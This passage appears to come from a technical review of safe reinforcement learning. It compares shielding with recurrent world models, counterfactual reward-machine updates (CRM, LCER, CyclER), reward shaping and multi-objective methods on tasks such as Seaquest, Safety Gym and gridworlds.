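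The limits on the sum of costs may explain part of the gap. Manganaris and colleagues tried limits of 0, 10, 40 and 60 and kept the best. If a violation costs 1 per step, a robot that crosses an unsafe region in eight steps has a cost of at most 8, which is within the three higher limits. With a limit of 0, a correct critic would reject every action if the estimate has to be strictly below the limit, as in the paper's definition of the constraint, because costs are never negative. The agent would always take the action it estimates to be safest and ignore its goals. A limit such as 0.5 would avoid both problems.

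We cannot tell from the low reward which of these happened. An agent earns a reward only near the final goal of a completed task, and a violation makes completion impossible, so reckless and overcautious agents both earn almost nothing. The result does support using the minimum-safety critic in practice, since it worked with a limit of 0 on every task. It is weaker evidence that a sum of costs with a well-chosen limit would fail.

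Manganaris and colleagues also trained a policy for a six-jointed robot arm in a storage cabinet. The arm had to reach three positions in order without touching the wall or the table. The policy succeeded in all 16 simulated test runs. They then ran it on a real arm without further training, but do not report a success rate for those runs. The simulated cabinet matched the real one exactly, and the safety rule stayed the same throughout, so this mainly tested whether the policy transfers to real hardware.

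### Recurrent memory instead of the product

The neural version of RECREG handles rules about the past differently, relying on the recurrent memory of a DreamerV3 model instead of a stored automaton state. During training, the automaton runs beside the agent and assigns a cost of 1 when it is in its violation state. The agent stores the image, action, reward and cost. The model learns to predict the images, rewards and costs from sequences of past images and actions. To predict a cost that depends on an earlier event, it has to retain that event in its memory.

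The task policy and the backup policy both learn from runs that the model simulates. Before each real action, the shield uses 512 simulated futures to estimate the risk and compares it with a 1% threshold.

Goodall and Belardinelli tested this on Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers. One rule required the submarine to keep enough oxygen, avoid enemies and surface only with a diver on board. Its automaton has five states. The other rule required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. Its automaton has to count the steps, so it has 32 states according to the appendix and 31 according to the main text.

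The table gives the mean return and violation rate over five seeds, with standard errors. Violation rates are in units of 10⁻⁴. AMBS (approximate model-based shielding) is an earlier method by Goodall and Belardinelli that also checks actions by simulating possible futures.

| Method | Return, 5-state rule | Violation rate, 5-state rule | Return, 32-state rule | Violation rate, 32-state rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
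| DreamerV3, no constraint | 2,440 ± 400 | 5.30 ± 0.66 | 2,440 ± 400 | 17.9 ± 5.8 |
| DreamerV3, augmented Lagrangian | 706 ± 162 | 9.83 ± 1.39 | 580 ± 54 | 1.86 ± 0.89 |
| AMBS | 2,350 ± 340 | 4.20 ± 0.22 | 2,480 ± 483 | 2.00 ± 0.77 |
| RECREG | 3,140 ± 326 | 4.43 ± 0.19 | 2,700 ± 364 | 2.52 ± 0.67 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 506 ± 8 | 25.6 ± 0.5 | 80 ± 11 | 16.8 ± 2.2 |
| CPO | 543 ± 47 | 23.9 ± 2.0 | 342 ± 17 | 22.0 ± 4.5 |

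RECREG had the highest mean return under both rules. Under the five-state rule, its violation rate was only 16% below that of the unconstrained agent, a difference not much larger than the standard errors. Goodall and Belardinelli point out that following this rule is close to good play anyway. Under the 32-state rule, RECREG reduced the rate by 86% without losing any return. AMBS had a slightly lower return and fewer violations than RECREG, but both differences are within the standard errors.

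RECREG's safety guarantee does not cover these reductions, because a 1% threshold at each of an episode's 27,000 steps adds up to 270, far more than any total risk the theorem allows. The listed settings also include a single discount factor of 0.997 for the critics, so this version appears to use ordinary rather than eventual discounting.

In Safety Gym, where the agent saw images from a front-facing camera, RECREG reduced violation rates by 89% to 96% compared with the unconstrained agent. Returns fell more than in Seaquest, by 22% in the easiest of the three tasks and by about 60% in the other two. The augmented Lagrangian kept more of the return but had more violations. The automata for these rules have only one state besides violation, so the results do not test whether remembering the rule's state helps the agent. Recurrent memory may still have helped the robot remember hazards that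 were out of view, which an automaton state would not do.

### Whether a network needs the product

The 32-state result is the best evidence that an agent can work without an explicit product, because the recurrent memory tracked a 30-step deadline well enough to prevent most violations. The shield predicts costs from the images, so after training the agent no longer needs the automaton or its labels, whereas an agent that uses the product needs correct labels for as long as it operates.

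No agent received the automaton state, so the experiment does not show that memory works as well as the product. RECREG, AMBS and the augmented Lagrangian all use the same kind of recurrent model, so comparing them isolates the effect of how each method handles cost. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO differ from these methods in too many ways for a comparison to show what memory contributed. RECREG's remaining violations could come from forgetting the deadline, from the shield's threshold or from chance, because the game randomly repeats the agent's previous action a quarter of the time. Giving the automaton state to an otherwise identical agent would show how many violations come from forgetting.

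A model with memory also has to learn to remember past events that the automaton state already records. The model trains on sequences of 64 steps. If a violation occurs at a random point in a sequence, the pickup 30 steps earlier is in the same sequence only about half of the time. If a robot stepped in a puddle hundreds of steps before a violation, the two events would never be in the same sequence, and the model would get little direct signal to remember the puddle. The automaton stays in "wet" for as long as necessary.

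The model also learns which events matter solely from the costs it observes. If the violation rate is per step, the unconstrained agent broke the 32-state rule about 1,800 times per million steps, which gives the model plenty of examples. An agent that had to be careful from the start would provide far fewer, and counterfactual updates should help most in that case.

A designer could combine the two approaches by keeping the recurrent model to track what the camera doesn't show and giving the policies and critics the automaton state as a separate input. If the model predicted labels instead of costs, the automaton could compute the safety cost of one imagined run from every automaton state. The recurrent memory might still contain information about the real history, such as a dry route through the house, and the critic might learn to rely on it and ignore the automaton state.

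## Experiments on the same methods with rewards instead of costs

Researchers have tested counterfactual updates far more often on automata that give rewards than on automata that assign costs. The update is the same in both cases, so the reward experiments provide some of the evidence missing from the cost experiments. In particular, several of them train neural networks on counterfactual samples.

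### CRM in tables and neural networks

Toro Icarte and colleagues compared learners with and without CRM on the same product states. They also tested automated reward shaping and a hierarchical method, which learns one policy for each transition of the reward machine and another to choose among them. The table gives the results for CRM. Most of them are learning curves, so there are few exact scores.

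| Test | Learner | Result with CRM | Effect of adding shaping | Run time without and with CRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office, 4 tasks | Q-table | Optimal policies, far sooner than without CRM | Helped | 2.9 s; 32.1 s |
| Minecraft-like world, 10 tasks | Q-table | A much larger lead than in the office | Helped | 1.3 min; 49.2 min |
| Water world, 10 tasks | Double DQN | Best final policies | Hurt | 3.1 h; 23.4 h |
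| Half-cheetah, laps | DDPG | About 9 laps per episode | No benefit | 7.7 h; 6.4 h |
| Half-cheetah, straight run | DDPG | Unreliable | No benefit | 7.1 h; 7.4 h |

In the office, the robot delivers coffee and mail or patrols four locations, and any task fails if the robot steps on a decoration. In the Minecraft-like world, the agent gathers materials and makes tools. Toro Icarte and colleagues call Q-learning alone hopeless there because rewards are so sparse. In the water world, the agent must touch moving balls in a given order.

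Part of CRM's lead came from sharing experience between tasks, because each step updated the machine states of every task. When the agent had to learn only the hardest office task, delivering both coffee and mail, CRM still learned faster than ordinary Q-learning, but by a smaller margin. An agent with one safety automaton is closer to this single-task case, so it would probably gain less from CRM than the agents in the multi-task experiments did.

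The neural networks with CRM also trained on larger batches of stored samples, n times the size of the baseline's for a machine with n states. Larger batches make each update less noisy, even if the extra samples contain little new information. A baseline with equally large batches of real transitions would have separated the effect of batch size from that of the counterfactual samples. But batch size is unlikely to explain the result for laps, because DDPG without CRM was still no better than random after 30 million steps.

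In that task, a simulated half-cheetah robot earns a reward of 1,000 for each lap between points A and B. On its way to B it sometimes drifts back to A, and CRM records this as a success for the machine state in which A is the goal. The hierarchical method completed about six laps, because its policies ran at full speed to each point and began to brake only after reaching it.

Toro Icarte and colleagues designed the straight run so that such accidental successes could not happen. The robot has to run past B, C, D and E to reach F, where it gets the only large reward. By then, the real machine is already in the state that gives this reward, so supposing it were in other states adds no successes. With CRM, the robot reached F in 120 steps in some runs, but not reliably. The hierarchical method took fewer than 90 steps.

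The safety rule "never touch the stove" resembles the straight run, while the carpet rule is more like the laps because a clean crossing produces a synthetic violation.

### Why shaping helped only in tables

The automated shaping runs value iteration on the machine's states and uses the negative of each state's value as its potential. In the coffee task with γ = 0.9, the potential is −0.9 before the robot has coffee, −1 afterwards and 0 at every ending. The shaped reward is 0.09 for each step looking for coffee and 0.9 for stepping on a decoration. The robot gets a positive reward for failing because shaping requires good and bad endings to have the same potential.

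The shaping terms cancel over a run, so the best policy stays the same, but they also act as an initial guess of the Q-values. The Q-tables started at 2 for every action, well above any correct value in this task. If the shaped tables also started at 2, shaping would be equivalent to starting an ordinary table at 1.1 before the agent gets coffee and 1.0 afterwards. The correct values are at most 0.9 and 1 respectively, so shaping would have removed most of the initial overestimate.

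A neural network's estimates usually start near zero. The same shaping then corresponds to initial estimates of −0.9 and −1, which are further from the correct values than zero is. The network also quickly learns that failing yields 0.9, but it may take much longer to learn that succeeding yields more. This could explain why shaping hurt in the water world, although Toro Icarte and colleagues did not test this explanation.

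Goodall and Belardinelli found that shaping a safety cost with a potential from value iteration made learning worse, even in the tabular case. A cost table that starts at zero has no inflated values for shaping to correct. The tabular successes with rewards are therefore weak evidence that a potential built the same way would help a cost critic.

### Changing the automaton states of a whole run

Voloshin and colleagues developed LTL-guided counterfactual experience replay (LCER) for tasks in which the agent has to keep returning to an accepting state, the same tasks that eventual discounting is used for. Some of the automata allow jumps, which change the automaton state without moving the agent. For "eventually reach the yellow zone and stay there", the agent jumps when it decides it has settled in the zone. If it leaves the zone after jumping, it has failed permanently.

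For Q-learning, LCER generates one sample per automaton state, as CRM does, and adds a sample for every available jump. The extra samples need no new data because a jump leaves the environment unchanged. The safety automata described here are deterministic and have no jumps, so for the carpet rule this version of LCER is the same as CRM.

The version for PPO differs more, because PPO needs the total reward from each step to the end of the run. It therefore has to relabel whole runs:

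1. Keep the environment states and actions of a real run.
2. Make one copy for each possible starting state of the automaton, and compute the later automaton states from the labels.
3. Wherever a copy had a jump available, add another copy in which the agent takes it.
4. Repeat step 3 until no new copies appear.

For a safety rule, relabelling whole runs can lose the most useful samples. Suppose a robot goes from the puddle to the hall, the mat, the hall again and the carpet. Whether the automaton starts in "wet" or "clean", it is in "clean" from the mat onwards, so neither relabelled copy of the run contains a violation. CRM considers the last step separately and records a violation for the "wet" state. A designer could recover this sample by also relabelling parts of runs, such as the part that starts after the mat.

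The relabelled runs also contain actions that the policy might not have chosen in the supposed automaton states. Voloshin and colleagues clip PPO's ratio of action probabilities to between 0.6 and 1.4. In the earlier hall example, the correct weights were 1/9 and 9, so a correction within this range would leave most of the mismatch uncorrected.

Each experiment compared the same learners with and without LCER over ten random seeds. The environments were two gridworlds, a continuous plane with coloured zones called Flatworld, and Carlo, a simple driving simulator. LCER clearly sped up learning in all of them except Carlo. The positive results with PPO therefore come only from the two Flatworld tasks, where the dynamics are very simple.

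Most of the tasks included a safety rule, such as avoiding a ghost or not crashing. But the agent earned a reward only for visiting accepting states, so breaking the rule and failing to reach the goal could have the same effect on the score. Voloshin and colleagues judged the final policies largely by looking at their paths, because the probability of satisfying such a task is hard to measure. The experiments show that the agents learned the combined task faster, but not whether they broke the rules less often while learning.

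### CyclER and a reward with a constraint

Shah and colleagues studied a problem closer to a CMDP. Their agent has an ordinary reward and a separate temporal logic formula, and the goal is to find the policy with the highest reward among those most likely to satisfy the formula. They maximise R(π) + λV(π), where V(π) is the value of visits to accepting states under eventual discounting.

Visits to accepting states are rare early in training. In one task, the agent has to visit red, green and yellow regions without entering a blue one before it earns anything from V. Cycle experience replay (CyclER) therefore pays for partial progress:

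1. Before training, a search lists the paths from the automaton's start to an accepting state and the cycles that lead from one accepting visit to the next, leaving out needless loops.
2. After a run, CyclER scores each path by paying 1/n for every transition the agent made along it, where n is the path's length.
3. It selects the path with the highest total and assigns those payments to the steps of the run.
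4. After each accepting visit, it does the same for the next part of the run, using the cycles.

Suppose the agent visits red, then green, but never yellow. A path that requires all three regions at once gives a reward of 0. A path that requires red, then green and yellow together, gives 1/2, and one that requires red, green and yellow in turn gives 2/3, so CyclER uses the last. CyclER rewards each transition only once between visits to accepting states, so the agent can't keep earning rewards by going around a loop that never reaches one. The agent's state must therefore record the transitions it has already made.

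Unlike potential-based shaping terms, these rewards do not cancel. Shah and colleagues prove that the resulting value still approximates the probability of satisfying the formula if failed runs stop visiting accepting states by some fixed time and the discount factor is close enough to 1. If the same design were used for costs, a safe policy could exceed the cost limit. For example, a robot that stepped into a puddle and then dried its feet would still have the cost of the puddle in its total. RECREG's cycle-inspired potential cancels such costs, so its good result on the bomb grid is not a test of CyclER.

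### How large the multiplier must be

Shah and colleagues also prove that a fixed multiplier is large enough if

λ > (R_max − R_min) / (ε(1 − γ))

R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards for one step. The gap ε is a lower bound on the difference in V between the best policies and all others. In the worst case, a policy that maximises V receives R_min at every step while some other policy receives R_max. Their returns then differ by (R_max − R_min)/(1 − γ), and λε has to exceed that difference.

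The gap always exists if there are finitely many policies. It can disappear if policies can come arbitrarily close to the best value of V without reaching it. In the house with the carpet, the probability p that a robot crosses with wet feet can be arbitrarily small, so there is no gap between the safest policies and the rest. If the robot may use only deterministic policies, the gap in discounted cost is 0.9. With step rewards from 0 to 10 and γ = 0.9, the formula requires a multiplier above 111, although any multiplier above 1.9 is enough.

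The theorem also covers a narrower problem than a CMDP, because it applies when the designer wants the lowest achievable cost. In the house example, a multiplier of 111 would make the robot always take the detour, even if the cost limit allowed an occasional wet crossing.

### CyclER's results

The experiments used PPO with five random seeds. In FlatWorld, the agent could also collect small bonuses away from the regions it had to visit. In ZonesEnv, a robot had to keep visiting four zones and lost a little reward in hazard areas. In ButtonsEnv, which also had bonus areas, it had to keep pressing two buttons while avoiding moving obstacles. Each cell gives the average number of accepting visits, then the ordinary reward.

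| Method | FlatWorld | ZonesEnv | ButtonsEnv |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyclER | 2.0; 45.3 | 1.8; −27.8 | 2.6; 30.4 |
| LCER | 0; 103.4 | 0; −3.8 | 0; 118.8 |
| LCER, trained without the ordinary reward | 0.8; 30.8 | 0; −2.7 | 0.6; 13.2 |

With both signals, the LCER agents ignored the formula and pursued the ordinary reward. Even a multiplier of 1,000 on the formula's signal had no effect, because the agents never received that signal. The planning agent in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* failed for a similar reason.

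FlatWorld gives the cleanest comparison, because in the other two environments CyclER also rewarded the agent for getting closer to its next target and LCER did not. In ZonesEnv, an agent could satisfy the formula without being safe, because the hazards affected only the ordinary reward. The CyclER agent was the only one to complete the task, and it had by far the lowest reward.

Shah and colleagues also varied the multiplier in FlatWorld. With a multiplier of 100, the agent made no accepting visits and earned a reward of 62.7. At 300 and 400, it made about two accepting visits and earned 37.2 and 34.3, respectively. They chose the multiplier for each environment by trying several values, so the experiments do not test adjusting it automatically to meet a limit.

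### Several objectives at once

*Leveraging Reward Machines for Efficient Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Aronis, Dastani and colleagues, 2026) keeps the objectives separate instead of weighting and adding them. To find the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse, it combines one reward machine per objective into a product machine that outputs a list of rewards. CRM applies directly, with a list of rewards in each synthetic sample.

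One experiment combined CRM with Pareto Q-learning, which stores a set of possible outcomes for each product state and action instead of a single number. The agent moved around a 5-by-5 grid with two buttons, A and B. One objective rewarded the sequence A, B, B, and the other rewarded B, A, A. In different versions, completing a sequence ended the episode, gave a reward only once, or gave a reward every time. Each learner trained for 50,000 steps, and a planner with full knowledge of the grid computed the true Pareto front for comparison.

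CRM sped up learning in all five combinations tested. It made the largest difference when one sequence was rewarded only once and the other every time. With CRM, the learner found the whole front of best outcomes. Without it, the learner found only a couple of them, because it settled early on one policy and the alternatives never caught up.

When both sequences were rewarded every time, CRM again found the whole front, but the learner without it finished with a higher hypervolume, a measure of how much of the outcome space the policies cover. Aronis and colleagues attribute this to the 200-step episodes, which were too short for CRM's long-term policies to run as planned. CRM still scored higher on expected utility, which averages over many ways of weighting the objectives, but it took 1.6 to 4.6 times as long to run.

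This is the closest of the reward experiments to a CMDP, because a designer could use return and negative cost as the two objectives. In the house with the carpet, the wet crossing and the detour would both be on the front, and the designer could mix them to meet the cost limit. A new limit would require a new mixture but no further training. However, Aronis and colleagues tested only a tiny deterministic grid, and neither objective measured a harm to avoid.

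They also write that automated shaping does not extend naturally to several objectives. The shaping theorem still holds there. With a separate potential for each objective, shaping shifts every policy's outcome by the same amount, so the Pareto front moves but keeps its shape.

### Counters and clocks

Bester and colleagues tested counterfactual updates on machines with counters. One task required the agent to observe one symbol as many times as it had earlier observed another. Their method needed fewer samples than CRM, but mainly because CRM needed a new machine and a new policy for each possible count. On a task without counting, the methods performed about equally well, as expected, because the two are the same algorithm in that case.

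*About Time* (2025) uses a similar method for reward machines with clocks, which can express deadlines. Its counterfactual samples change the clock readings and waiting times but not the machine states. They raised returns and shortened episodes in Taxi and Frozen Lake, two standard gridworlds. This suggests that such samples could also help with safety rules that have a deadline, such as reaching a medic within ten steps.

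### What changes when the automaton charges a cost

A task automaton rewards the agent for moving through its states, while a safety automaton penalises the agent for reaching the automaton's final state. The agent therefore corrects its mistakes about rewards and costs differently. If it overestimates a reward, it pursues the reward and discovers the error. If it overestimates a cost, it stays away and may never discover the error, and if it underestimates a cost, it discovers the error by breaking the rule. CRM helped the half-cheetah find rewards it would otherwise have missed, whereas a cost critic needs counterfactual samples so that the agent can learn about violations without committing them.

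A task agent succeeds more often as it improves, so an ordinary learner gradually gets the data it needs. Violations of a safety rule, however, should become rarer during training. As wet crossings become a smaller share of all crossings, counterfactual updates multiply the samples for them by a larger factor. A replay buffer of limited size also discards old violations, while each dry crossing adds a new synthetic violation. The benefit of counterfactual updates for costs may therefore grow during training, which experiments with rewards cannot show. This benefit disappears if the robot learns to avoid the carpet altogether.

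A reward learner also only needs to rank its actions correctly, whereas a cost critic's estimates must have the right magnitude because they are compared with a limit. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the related point that an agent that loses 100 for a collision may still choose to collide if it expects to gain more elsewhere, which is why a CMDP measures reward and cost separately.

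The reward experiments mostly do not measure safety violations separately from task learning. In the office, a robot that steps on a decoration loses only the reward for the unfinished task. The learning curves show the average reward per step but not how many decorations the robot broke during learning, so a method that learned the task in half the time but broke more decorations could have the better curve.
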